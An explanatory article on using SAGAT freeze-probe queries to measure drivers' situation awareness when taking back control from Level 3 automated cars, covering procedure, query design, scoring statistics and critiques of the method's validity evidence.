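# Measuring driver situation awareness with SAGAT after automated driving

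## What is situation awareness, and why does a driver lose it when the car drives?

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next as a situation changes. The term came into research from military aviation, where fighter pilots used it for the understanding of a dogfight that lets one pilot act before the other. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have since applied it to air traffic control, anaesthesia, nuclear power plants and driving. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave it its best-known definition and developed a way to measure it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which an experimenter freezes a simulation without warning and asks the operator what was going on. Endsley built SAGAT for fighter pilots, but researchers now use it on people who have been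 reading or playing a game in a car that drives itself and must suddenly take back the wheel.

### One motorway scene at three levels

Endsley (1995) defined situation awareness as having three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the things in the surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) adopts this definition for driving.

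A driver is in the middle lane of a German motorway at 120 km/h when a van ahead brakes. The left-hand mirror shows a car about 30 metres back, going 36 km/h faster. Level 1 awareness is noticing the van, its brake lights and the car in the mirror. Level 2 is connecting the brake lights with a yellow sign the driver passed half a minute ago, and understanding that they mean roadworks and that the lane is probably about to close. Level 3 is working out that the car on the left gains 10 metres every second and will be alongside in about three seconds, just when the driver would like to pull out. So the driver brakes, lets the car pass and moves over behind it.

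The higher levels depend on the lower ones, so a driver cannot project the path of a car they have not seen. A driver can also see a vehicle without understanding what is happening. They might notice the van and assume its driver is nervous, or see both vehicles and fail to connect their movements. A picture of the left lane that was correct five seconds ago may be wrong now, so drivers have to keep updating it, and what they already know guides where they look next.

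Endsley uses "situation awareness" for a state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of acquiring it, which includes looking in the mirror. Endsley also separates awareness from the decision that follows. Awareness doesn't determine that decision, so a driver who fully understands the situation can still choose badly, and one who understands almost none of it can still avoid a crash by braking hard.

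### The levels of automation, and what "highly automated" means

Driving automation also has numbered levels, which are unrelated to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines them on a scale from 0 to 5. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) describes the important ones. At Level 2, the car can keep its lane and brake at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive and be able to step in at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may turn away from the traffic in certain situations, but must be able to take over when the car signals with enough lead time. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area of operation, and a Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere.

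The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for situation awareness because Level 3 systems are designed to let the driver do things like read a book, which would be misuse of a Level 2 car.

European researchers and German manufacturers often call Level 3 automation "highly automated driving". BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) uses the phrase for a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and "temporarily divert their attention away from the road". The phrase is easy to confuse with SAE's name for Level 4, high driving automation. SAE calls Level 3 conditional driving automation. Older studies often use "highly automated" without a level number, and the instructions given to participants are then a better guide than the label. If participants could look away and had to respond to a signal, the study is in substance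 about Level 3.

Private buyers have very few such cars available in late 2026, fewer than a year earlier. Germany has been the main market. BMW introduced its system in the 7 Series in 2024, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and planned to drop it with the model's facelift in April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Mercedes-Benz sold a rival system, Drive Pilot, in the S-Class and the electric EQS, most recently for speeds up to 95 km/h. Pforzheimer-Zeitung reported that by November 2026 the revised S-Class no longer had Drive Pilot and BMW no longer offered its system. S&P Global (2026) expected the EQS to lose Drive Pilot too, and attributed the withdrawals to cost and weak demand, because customers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for something that worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and, for most of the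 time it was on sale, in slow traffic.

In the United States, Mercedes limited Drive Pilot to California and Nevada and to 40 mph (64 km/h), and is replacing it with a Level 2 system, according to WardsAuto. Some owners still have cars with the old equipment, and it was unclear what would happen to existing users, according to InsideEVs' *Mercedes Level 3 Drive Pilot canceled*.

China is slowly moving the other way. Products from two carmakers, Changan and BAIC, received conditional approval in December 2025, and a second round of approvals was under way in October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 央广网's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). The approved cars did not go to private owners. Beijing's police gave the city's first Level 3 number plates to three cars belonging to a mobility company, according to the finance site 中金在线's *“准入许可”不等于大规模量产* (2025). Other carmakers are still testing.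 Volkswagen has a permit for Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). BYD has a similar permit, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). General Motors is aiming for "eyes-off" driving in 2028, according to St. John and Householder's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (2026).

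The first German automated driving systems worked mainly in traffic jams. The next ones are meant for flowing motorway traffic. United Nations rules now allow such systems to drive at up to 130 km/h, although S&P Global counts only a few countries that have put this into national law. A car covers about 17 metres a second at 60 km/h and 33 at 120 km/h, so a driver who takes the same time to look up and understand the scene covers twice as much road at the higher speed.

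### How a takeover runs

Before a takeover, the car is driving and the driver is busy with a non-driving task, such as reading, typing or watching a film. When the system encounters a situation it cannot handle, or reaches the end of the stretch it may drive on, it gives a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the display.

Researchers measure two intervals from the takeover request. The time budget, which some papers call lead time, ends at the event that makes the takeover necessary, such as the point where the lane closes. The takeover time ends when the driver starts to drive manually. The experimenter can set the time budget as part of the situation, but the takeover time depends on the driver.

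Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the takeover request comes seven seconds, or 233 metres, before a closed lane. The driver drops the phone, looks up, takes the wheel and begins to steer after three seconds. The car has gone 100 metres by then, which leaves four seconds and 133 metres. The three-second takeover time shows that the driver responded with time to spare, but not whether the driver knew about the car coming up on the left when the steering began. The driver may have resumed manual driving before regaining situation awareness.

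### Out of the loop

Researchers describe the driver's state before the request as "out of the loop". The loop is the control loop of engineering, a cycle of sensing what is happening, responding, and sensing the effect of the response. Merat and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. Experiments in the following years found that pilots who had been outside the manual control loop were slower to notice changes in how the aircraft handled and recovered less well. In the 1990s Endsley, with Esin Kiris and David Kaber, turned the phrase into a formal concept and tied it to awareness, since an operator who is out of the loop may know less about the state of the system.

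In research on driving, some authors used "out of the loop" to mean that the driver's hands were off the wheel, and others to mean that the driver's mind was elsewhere. Merat and colleagues, a working group of academics, government researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, report that even they disagreed at first about what the loop was. They agreed to define it by whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver monitors the situation.

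| State | Physical control | Monitoring the situation |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes |
| On the loop | No | Yes |
| Out of the loop | Yes or no | No |

A driver who is daydreaming is out of the loop even with both hands on the wheel. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be on the loop. A Level 3 driver reading a book is out of the loop by design, and Merat and colleagues point out that a camera watching such a driver is useful only for checking that the person is present, awake and able to notice a takeover request. They treat being in, on and out of the loop as a continuum, since a driver can be partly engaged.

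When the car takes over the steering, the driver also loses knowledge of the road, because in manual driving that knowledge comes from doing the driving. To stay in lane, a driver keeps glancing between the road just ahead and the road further off, and senses the effect of small corrections through forces in the wheel, movements of the seat and changes in sound. Lane keeping is the fastest of three nested tasks, with a cycle of seconds or less. Above it are manoeuvring, such as changing lanes or responding to a braking van, which takes seconds to minutes, and finding the way, which takes minutes to hours. Each task affects the others. For example, a driver who means to take the next exit looks at the right-hand lane and so knows what is in it.

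Once the car steers and brakes, the driver loses part of this flow of sensation and, more importantly, no longer needs to look. In the studies that Merat and colleagues review, drivers' gaze generally becomes more scattered as automation increases, and they look less at the middle of the road and more at the non-driving task. If the driver in the motorway scene has been reading, they have not seen the yellow sign or watched the car on the left come up from behind.

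In 2018 the group described the idea that automation compromises drivers' ability to step in as a common suggestion without concrete evidence. Much of its list of likely consequences came from aviation and still needed testing on real roads. The three definitions record what experts agreed the terms mean. They help researchers state the problem exactly, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is.

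The definitions show why returning the eyes to the road does not by itself restore awareness. For Merat and colleagues, monitoring a situation requires understanding how it will develop as well as attending to the driving. In the motorway scene, the driver's first glance forward after the request shows the van and its brake lights, which restores part of level 1 almost at once. The yellow sign is behind the car and the driver can no longer see it, so the roadworks are harder to infer. The driver needs a separate look in the mirror for the car on the left, and one brief look shows its position but hardly its speed. Someone driving manually would have collected all this over the previous half minute, without effort and mostly without noticing.

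The driver also has to know what the car is doing. Merat and colleagues count the automation's actions and current state as part of the situation, and they list unnoticed mode changes among the known hazards. A driver who knows where every other vehicle is can still be in serious trouble if they wrongly believe that the system is still braking. The group left it to further studies to determine whether drivers can go straight from out of the loop to in the loop or need a period of watching in between.

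### Nobody can see awareness

Situation awareness concerns what a person knows, which no instrument can measure directly. Researchers can observe what drivers do, have them rate their own awareness, or ask them questions and check the answers.

Observing drivers is the most common way to measure their awareness. Merat and colleagues found that research on drivers' awareness had relied mostly on where people look, because gaze is easy to record. They also found that studies of the return to manual driving had concentrated on how long drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel, put their feet on the pedals and begin to steer. Carmakers also record signals from the body. St. John and Householder report that General Motors records volunteers' eye movements, heart stress and sweating in its Michigan simulator. But drivers can look at a car without taking it in. Response times have a worse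 problem. If late braking is used to prove that a driver had lost awareness, then lost awareness cannot also explain the late braking. Critics have called the whole concept of situation awareness circular for this reason, and avoiding the problem requires a measure of awareness that does not depend on how well the person then drove.

Self-ratings are independent in that sense and easy to collect, but people cannot report what they do not know they missed. A driver who never looked in the left mirror may feel fully aware of the traffic until a car appears alongside.

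An experimenter can test situation awareness by asking questions that have a right answer. A driving simulator records where every vehicle was, so the experimenter can ask whether there was a car in the left lane and check the answer against the record. The score then doesn't depend on what the driver felt or did next. However, the experimenter has to stop the drive to ask, during the few seconds in which the driver is trying to catch up on what is happening around the car.

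## How does SAGAT work, step by step?

Endsley developed SAGAT in the 1980s at Northrop, an American aircraft manufacturer, to find out whether a new cockpit display or sensor helped fighter pilots know more about a fight. Endsley presented the method in 1988 at a conference on aerospace electronics. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes a comparison of old and new cockpit electronics that Endsley also published in 1988. Pilots' answers to the queries showed that an upgraded targeting system had made them better at finding enemy aircraft.

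By the mid-1990s Endsley had written detailed instructions for SAGAT. Most of its users still worked with fighter simulations, though researchers in air traffic control and nuclear power had begun to adapt it. Endsley also named driving as a possible future use. An experimenter who applies SAGAT to a new job has to write new queries but can keep the rest of the procedure.

### Deciding what to ask

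The experimenter first has to establish what a person doing the job needs to know. Endsley's method for this is goal-directed task analysis, in which the experimenter interviews people who know the job well and writes down their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. That information covers all three levels of awareness. The analysis takes a lot of time and effort, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*.

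For the driver approaching roadworks on the motorway, one goal is to avoid a collision, and one decision under that goal is whether to move left now. To decide, the driver needs to know the position and speed of the car in the left lane (level 1), whether the gap is large enough (level 2), and where that car will be once the manoeuvre is under way (level 3). To brake instead, the driver needs to know what is behind. A full analysis of driving also covers route finding, speed limits and the state of the car, and it produces far more items than anyone could ask about in a few minutes.

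So the experimenter has to shorten the list, and published studies often omit how this was done. *When is more actually better?* (de Zwart, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), which Endsley co-wrote, points out that the selection can then differ between studies without explanation.

*Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving* (Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth, 2023) explains how its queries were chosen in more detail than most studies do. The researchers gathered items that earlier studies had asked about, 56 for a takeover at roadworks and 62 for a takeover at an accident. These ranged from the speed of the car in the left lane to the number of workers on the site. In an online survey, 78 people rated how much each item mattered for taking over safely. The researchers then chose 21 queries per scenario that covered all three levels of situation awareness, that drivers could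 answer within six minutes, and that drivers could not easily predict. Because the initial list came from earlier questionnaires rather than an analysis of the driver's goals, it was likely to miss anything those studies had overlooked.

### What driving queries look like

In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025) showed 18 young drivers eight-second road videos on a desktop screen, with three kinds of head-up display added. The drivers pressed a key or clicked a mouse when they wanted to take over, and the experimenter then froze the scene and asked about it. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) had 340 people watch videos of an automated car online and answer three queries about each scenario, one for each level of situation awareness. The table lists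 the takeover queries from the first study and the queries about a pedestrian from the second.

| Level | After a takeover | With a pedestrian in front of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | Which direction did the traffic come from? What was the speed limit? | Which road user was in front of the car? |
| 2, comprehension | Which direction seemed dangerous and made you take over? Which way must you go at the next intersection? | What drew your attention in this situation? |
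| 3, projection | Which vehicle was closest when you decided to take over? What should you do next? | If the drive resumed, what would need your extra attention or intervention? |

Level 1 queries are easier to write than higher-level ones because they ask about physical facts. Zhou and colleagues class the question about the closest vehicle as projection (level 3), but a driver could answer it from one good look, without predicting what any vehicle would do. Their last query asks what the driver should do, which in Endsley's scheme is a decision, not part of awareness. A clearer level 3 query for the motorway scene would ask whether the car on the left would draw alongside within five seconds if nobody changed speed.

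The pedestrian queries were multiple choice, and the answer options for the comprehension query included the pedestrian's intention to cross the street. Those options could reveal the pedestrian to a participant who had missed them. In an interview with de Zwart and colleagues, Endsley warned that very specific questions can give participants cues and so alter the awareness the experimenter wants to measure.

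Both studies also used videos, so the participants could watch but not steer. When nuclear researchers tried SAGAT on recordings of a control room, Endsley remarked that nobody knew how much awareness differs between people watching a situation and people working in it. The difference may matter less for automated driving, where the person is a passenger until the takeover, but it matters again once the person starts to drive.

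### Running a freeze

Participants practise first. The experimenter explains the procedure and how to answer each query, then halts several training runs at short intervals. Endsley found that three to five practice freezes are usually enough. Without them, a driver may answer wrongly in the first real freeze only because they misunderstood the question. Some driving studies provide less practice. The practice drive in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) included a sample question during a pause and a chance to practise answering at an intersection.

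In the real runs, participants do the task as they normally would and treat the queries as secondary. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment they cannot foresee and blanks all the displays, because a driver who could still see the left-hand mirror would read the answer off it. If several people share a simulation, the experimenter stops and questions them all at the same time, forbids them to talk, and then restarts the simulation for everyone at once.

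A freeze is seldom long enough to ask every query, so the experimenter draws some at random from the full set. Over many freezes, each condition gets a similar mix of queries, which makes the scores comparable. Random selection also prevents participants from preparing. If drivers learned that every freeze included a question about the left lane, they would watch that lane more and answer better, but perhaps watch the car behind them less. An experimenter who asked only about the left lane would mistake this shift in attention for better awareness.

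Endsley allows the experimenter to leave out queries that the simulation cannot support, such as one about malfunctions in a simulator that has none. The experimenter can also ask a particular query at every freeze, as long as they mix it with a random selection from the whole set.

Participants should try to answer every query, even if it seems unimportant. A pilot who has not noticed an enemy aircraft will see little point in a question about its position, although that position may be the most important fact. Also, if the experimenter asked only about urgent matters, participants could use the questions to work out where to look when the simulation resumed.

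Participants who are unsure should guess, and Endsley does not penalize wrong guesses, because people also fill gaps from experience when they make real decisions. A driver who has not checked the left lane but knows that it is rarely empty at rush hour will act as if it is occupied. Participants who don't feel able to guess may skip to the next query. Avetisyan and colleagues instead offered "I don't know" as an answer, which probably reduces lucky guesses but also discards some of this partial knowledge.

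The freeze ends after a fixed time, however many queries the participant has answered, and the simulation resumes where it stopped. In Endsley's own tests with pilots, freezes of up to two minutes did not harm later performance, and participants could still recall the scene after five minutes.

### When to freeze, and how often

Endsley recommends random freeze times because participants in earlier studies worked out the pattern when freezes came at set times or with particular events. A driver who expects a freeze at every lane closure will look around carefully when approaching one, and will then score higher than they would have without that warning.

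As an informal rule, no freeze should come in the first three to five minutes of a run, because participants need that time to build a picture of the situation. Freezes should be at least a minute apart, presumably so participants can rebuild the picture after an interruption. Endsley found no ill effects from as many as three freezes in a 15-minute run.

With random timing, some freezes fall in critical moments and others when little is going on. Endsley regards this as a good sample of a person's awareness across situations, and suggests that the experimenter can analyze busy and quiet moments separately. Random timing works for a long air battle, but a takeover lasts only seconds and a random freeze would usually miss it, so researchers studying takeovers tend to choose when to freeze the simulation.

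Each freeze gives at most one answer per query, so an experiment needs many freezes. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per query were enough for each design when the same people tried every design. Suppose 20 drivers each make one run with each of two displays, and each run has three freezes. If the experimenter draws half of the queries at each freeze, the 60 freezes per display give about 30 answers to each query, the bottom of Endsley's range. An experimenter who also wants to measure driving performance may need more runs, because Endsley suggests keeping half of the runs free of freezes as a precaution.

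### Scoring the answers

The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's record, but the record does not contain the answers to some higher-level queries. For example, it can show the size of a gap in metres, but not whether the gap was dangerous. In those cases, an experienced observer with access to all the information decides the correct answer. Scores at levels 2 and 3 can therefore depend partly on the observer's judgement, while most level 1 scores do not.

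Endsley recommends marking each answer right or wrong. For quantities, the experimenter sets a tolerance band around the true value. In Endsley's example, a pilot's estimate of ground speed may be up to 10 mph (16 km/h) off. If the band for a car travelling at 120 km/h is 10 km/h on either side, an answer of 112 is right, while 131 and 160 are both scored as wrong. This discards the size of the error, but Endsley considered that less troublesome than having to work with it. A wider band raises the scores, so the experimenter should fix it before looking at the answers.

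Unanswered queries count as wrong, and queries the experimenter did not ask at that freeze are excluded. The result is the percentage of correct answers for each query in each condition.

Many studies combine these percentages into one total. Endsley advises against this in the interview with de Zwart and colleagues, because a total can conceal a trade-off. A head-up display might make drivers more aware of their speed but less aware of something else, leaving the total unchanged. Mark Young, another expert they interviewed, questioned whether a driver who answers seven out of ten queries correctly is 70% aware, because some queries matter more than others. Schwindt and colleagues weighted each query by the importance ratings from their survey, which raised the average score in the roadworks scenario from 46% to 56%. A SAGAT percentage is therefore most useful for comparing conditions that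 share the same queries and scoring, and is not very informative as an absolute measure of awareness.

Answers scored as right or wrong also need suitable statistics. Analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing averages across conditions, assumes that scores vary about equally within each condition, but the variance of a proportion depends on its true value. If the true proportion of right answers is p and there are n answers, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. With 20 answers, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points when p is 50%, but only about 5 when p is 95%.

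Endsley's remedy is the arcsine transformation. Its usual form replaces each proportion p with arcsin √p, in radians. The variance of the new value is roughly 1/(4n) for any p not near 0% or 100%, so the researcher can run an analysis of variance on the transformed values.

Endsley also lists tests that work directly on the right and wrong answers. The chi-square test suits experiments with different people in each condition. It compares the numbers of right and wrong answers with the numbers expected if the condition made no difference. Cochran's Q suits experiments in which the same people answer in every condition. It uses only the answers of people who were right in some conditions and wrong in others, because someone who is always right or always wrong provides no evidence of a difference.

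### An invented example

In this invented example, 20 drivers have just taken over from an automated car, and another 20 have been driving manually. The experimenter freezes each drive once and asks, "Was there a car in the left lane?" There was one in half of each group's drives. Twelve of the drivers who took over from automation (60%) answer correctly, compared with 17 of the manual drivers (85%).

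A driver who knows nothing about the left lane has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a share k of the drivers know the answer and the rest guess, the expected proportion of correct answers is p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. If 60% of the answers are correct, an estimated 20% of the drivers knew the answer. If 85% are correct, the estimate is 70%.

Endsley's instructions don't include this correction. The correction assumes that drivers either know the answer or guess at random with a 50% chance of being right, which conflicts with the idea that a guess can draw on experience. It also doubles the gap from 25 points to 50 without adding any evidence, because it doubles the uncertainty too. The chi-square test therefore uses the original counts.

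Altogether, 29 of the 40 answers were right and 11 were wrong. If automation made no difference, each group of 20 should have about 14.5 right answers and 5.5 wrong ones. All four actual counts differ from these by 2.5. The researcher squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = 6.25/14.5 + 6.25/14.5 + 6.25/5.5 + 6.25/5.5 ≈ 3.1

With two groups and two possible outcomes, the conventional threshold for significance is 3.84, so a value of 3.1 is not significant. It corresponds to p ≈ .08, which means that a difference at least this large would occur in about 8% of such experiments if automation had no effect. The arcsine transformation gives nearly the same result. The two proportions become 0.886 and 1.173, which differ by about 1.8 standard errors, less than the 1.96 required for significance.

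This doesn't show that the two groups were equally aware. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected gap runs from −2 to 52 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. If the experimenter tested 40 drivers per group and got the same proportions (24 and 34 right answers), chi-square would double to about 6.3 and p would fall to about .01.

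The experimenter could instead have the same 20 drivers do both drives. Suppose 12 are right both times, five are right only when driving manually, three are wrong both times, and nobody is right only after automation. The totals are still 12 right after automation and 17 right after manual driving. With two conditions, Cochran's Q is the squared difference between the numbers of drivers who switched in each direction, divided by the total number who switched. Here that is 5²/5 = 5, with p ≈ .03. However, Q is an approximation that works poorly with only five switches, and an exact calculation gives p ≈ .06.

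A study with 21 queries might run such a test 21 times. Even if automation affected none of the answers, about one test would be expected to give p < .05 by chance. Researchers who follow Endsley's advice to analyse each query separately therefore need to choose the important queries in advance or set a stricter threshold, which requires more drivers.

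## What doubts did Endsley raise about the method, and what did the tests show?

A freeze interrupts the task under study, and the answers to the queries then depend on what the participant remembers of it. Either could distort the scores. Endsley tested both possibilities on fighter pilots in experiments published between 1990 and 1995. Endsley also warned that queries can steer attention and that people who only watch a situation may differ from those who take part in it, but there is much less evidence on these two points.

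Researchers have since used SAGAT in more than 150 studies. Later authors rely mainly on a review of the results by Endsley, who invented the method and has a company, SA Technologies, that does research on situation awareness.

### Does memory fade during the freeze?

In a two-minute freeze, the participant answers the last query about two minutes after the displays go blank. People asked to remember a few unrelated letters while doing something else forget most of them within half a minute. If pilots forgot the combat situation as quickly, their SAGAT scores would depend partly on how early each query came up.

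If memory faded during a freeze, answers given late in the freeze would be worse than those given early. The experimenter asks the queries in random order, so the same query comes early in some freezes and late in others, and its answers can be compared. Endsley reports in *Direct Measurement of Situation Awareness in Simulations of Dynamic Systems* that participants could answer for five or six minutes without any sign of such a decline. The freezes in Endsley's later experiments lasted only two minutes.

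This result doesn't show whether participants forgot anything in the first few seconds, because anything they forgot before they had read and answered the first query would be missing from both early and late answers. The participants were also pilots, who could relate what they saw to years of experience. Someone with less experience, or with only a few seconds to look around, might remember less.

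### Does the threat of a freeze change behaviour?

Endsley wrote that the greatest concern about SAGAT was that it might be intrusive, changing the behaviour or awareness it is meant to record. Earlier experiments had found that pilots performed as well in runs with freezes as in runs without them. But pilots who know that a freeze may come could behave differently whether or not it comes, for example by memorising positions when they should be fighting. Comparing runs with and without freezes would not reveal this effect.

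Endsley therefore tested the threat of a freeze separately. Six former military fighter pilots, aged 33 to 57 and with an average of about 2,800 flying hours, each flew 15 trials, for a total of 90. In each trial, the pilot flew a single simulated aircraft into enemy territory against four computer-controlled fighters and tried to shoot down as many as possible and survive. In a third of the trials, Endsley told the pilot that only performance would count. In another third, Endsley warned the pilot that a freeze might come, and the simulation froze at a random moment for two minutes. In the remaining third, the pilot heard the same warning but no freeze followed.

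Endsley compared the three conditions with an analysis of variance. The F statistic is the variation between conditions divided by the variation within them, so it should be around 1 if the conditions make no difference. For enemy aircraft shot down, F was 0.15 (p = .861), and the averages were almost identical. For the pilots' own losses, F was 1.53 (p = .223). Pilots died slightly more often when they expected a freeze that did not come, but the difference was not significant. The pilots said afterwards that the warning had been irrelevant to them. Endsley concluded that neither a freeze nor the threat of one has a significant effect on performance.

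The experiment was too small to support such a general conclusion. Each condition had 30 trials, so the test could rule out only a very large effect on survival. As a hypothetical example, suppose pilots lost their aircraft in nine of the 30 trials (30%) in each of two conditions. The third condition would then need about 17 losses (57%) for F to reach the 3.1 required for significance. Fifteen losses (50%) would give an F of only 1.7, close to the 1.53 that Endsley found. The evidence on kills is more reassuring because the averages barely differed.

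The analysis also treated the 90 trials as if 90 different people had flown them. Differences in skill between the six pilots therefore counted as random noise, which makes a small effect of the freezes harder to detect. Results from six people are also weak evidence of how others would react. If one person in five changes their behaviour when a freeze might happen, a random sample of six has a 26% chance of containing no such person. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found ten papers on situation awareness that treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. They consider such results generally uninterpretable.

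Endsley measured only kills and losses, so the experiment could not show whether expecting a freeze changes pilots' awareness. A pilot who expects questions might keep closer track of every aircraft, score higher on SAGAT, and still shoot down the same number. Unchanged performance therefore does not establish Endsley's inference that pilots were not preparing for the queries, even unconsciously.

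### Do the queries give anything away?

Random timing and random choice of queries make it hard for participants to prepare, but only if the queries cover the whole task. Cutting the list to a few items about the neighbouring lanes removes most of this protection, even if the computer still picks among them at random.

Asking a question can also affect the answer. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a *Human Factors* review of earlier reviews, describes an objection that Nadine Sarter and David Woods made in 1995. They argued that the questions can act as retrieval cues, which influence what participants recall and how relevant they think it is. For example, a driver on the motorway may have noticed a dark shape in the left-hand mirror without giving it any thought. When asked whether there was a car in the left lane, the driver may work out for the first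 time that the shape was a car. SAGAT would then credit the driver with awareness that the question created. The driver also has a new reason to look left when the simulation resumes.

Selecting queries at random spreads such cues over the whole situation but does not remove them. To measure their effect, an experimenter could ask some participants about the left lane and others about something else, then compare how often each group looks left after the restart. The experiment with pilots provides only indirect evidence, because it compared performance and not where pilots looked.

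Endsley did not test how passive viewing affects awareness. In the nuclear researchers' study with control-room recordings, the viewers were also new to the material, so any difference between their scores and those of the operators on duty could come from either their passive role or their lack of familiarity. Watching could raise scores because a viewer has more attention to spare, or lower them because a viewer has no decisions to make and so has less reason to look for particular information. Endsley thought that recordings might still produce useful data.

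### What do the later studies show?

By the mid-1990s, Endsley could cite several kinds of evidence that SAGAT was valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. The queries covered matters relevant to fighter pilots, and pilots with higher scores did better in simulated combat. Scores were also consistent when people repeated the test, although only four people had done so.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, first published online in 2019, draws on a much broader base of 243 studies that used SAGAT or related methods, chiefly SPAM, in which people answer questions while the task continues. It examines sensitivity (how often a measure detects a difference in awareness that theory predicts), predictive validity (how well scores predict performance) and intrusiveness. The table shows the main results, as reported by Moens and colleagues and Bakdash and colleagues.

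| Result | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected an expected difference | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance, leaving out results that were not significant | .46 | .41 |

The SAGAT sensitivity figure comes from 152 studies, which compared things such as displays, levels of automation or degrees of expertise. Sensitivity depended on how researchers used the method, but not on the field of work or the participants' experience. Some researchers had asked questions only at the end of a run, frozen the simulation only once or twice, or combined all the answers into one score. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the scenario, enough participants and separate analyses by level or query, sensitivity was 94%. That implies about 80% for the other 88.

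These percentages are hard to interpret because the expected difference may not have existed in every study. If a new display doesn't help its users, an accurate measure will find no difference, but the study will still count against the measure. Studies that find a difference are also more likely to be published.

Bakdash and colleagues also point out a problem with the scoring, which counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant. At the usual 5% threshold, three independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. One criterion for proper use is separate analysis, which increases the number of tests, so part of the rise from 80% to 94% could come from the extra tests. False positives at these rates could not produce a 94% success rate on their own, so the figures still suggest that SAGAT often detects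 real differences, though they don't measure how large those differences were.

None of the 11 studies detected harm, which is encouraging, but this result has the same weakness as the pilot experiment. Even if each study had been certain to detect harm, 0 out of 11 would be compatible with harm in up to about 24% of such studies (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and small studies can easily miss it. Bakdash and colleagues object that the meta-analysis treats a non-significant result as if it showed no effect. The contrast with SPAM is more informative. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, so studies of this kind can detect intrusiveness when it is large enough.

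### Do people with higher scores perform better?

Bakdash and colleagues examined predictive validity most closely. For each paper, Endsley gave a measure one point if at least one of its correlations with performance was significant, and half a point if the best was only marginally significant (p below .10). A measure therefore got the same full point whether one or all ten of its ten correlations in a paper were significant.

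This makes a high score likely even when the true relationship is modest. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is .29, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three independent tests is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

Endsley also left out non-significant correlations when calculating the average correlation between awareness scores and performance. In a sample of 24, a correlation has to be about .27 to be marginally significant, so no study of that size could contribute a lower value. Bakdash and colleagues collected all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, covering SAGAT, SPAM and queries asked at the end of a trial. Only 117 met the significance threshold. Endsley's averages for the three measures have a mean of .46, but the average of all the reported correlations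 was .29. SAGAT on its own showed a similar pattern. A correlation of .46 means that awareness scores account for about 21% of the variation in performance, compared with about 8% for a correlation of .29.

Even .29 may be too high. Fourteen of the papers mentioned another 139 results without details, or left out results that their authors must have calculated. Most of these were probably small, because researchers tend to omit results that are not significant.

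Endsley selected results because, as she reasonably argued, not all awareness is relevant to all performance. A driver's knowledge of the speed limit should have little to do with how well they avoid a van, and including such unrelated pairs of measures in an average lowers the overall correlation. But Endsley used statistical significance to decide which pairs were relevant, so the selected pairs were bound to show a relationship. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the relevant pairs before they see the data. In a takeover study, they could predict that knowing about the car in the left lane will matter to drivers who change lanes but not to those who brake.

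Later meta-analyses also found modest correlations between situation awareness and performance. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers on ten measures of awareness and found an average correlation of .26. Individual results varied so much that a new one could plausibly fall anywhere between −.15 and .60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics* of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a moderate positive relationship with task performance.

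SAGAT scores can correlate weakly with performance even if SAGAT measures awareness well, since performance also depends on what people decide and how well they carry it out. Moens and colleagues mention a review of sports research in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, and the reviewers suggested that physical ability mattered too. But if a strong correlation counts in favour of SAGAT while other factors can always explain a weak one, the correlation does not test the method very well. Experiments that change what people know, for example by hiding a mirror, test SAGAT more clearly because the experimenter knows which answers should get worse.

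### How independent is the evidence?

Moens and colleagues searched five databases up to February 2025 and found 14 systematic reviews of ways to measure situation awareness. The reviews covered at least 477 separate studies and 38 measurement tools, six of which researchers had used with drivers. SAGAT had more extensive evidence of validity than any other tool, and Moens and colleagues recommend it as current best practice if researchers follow the published procedure.

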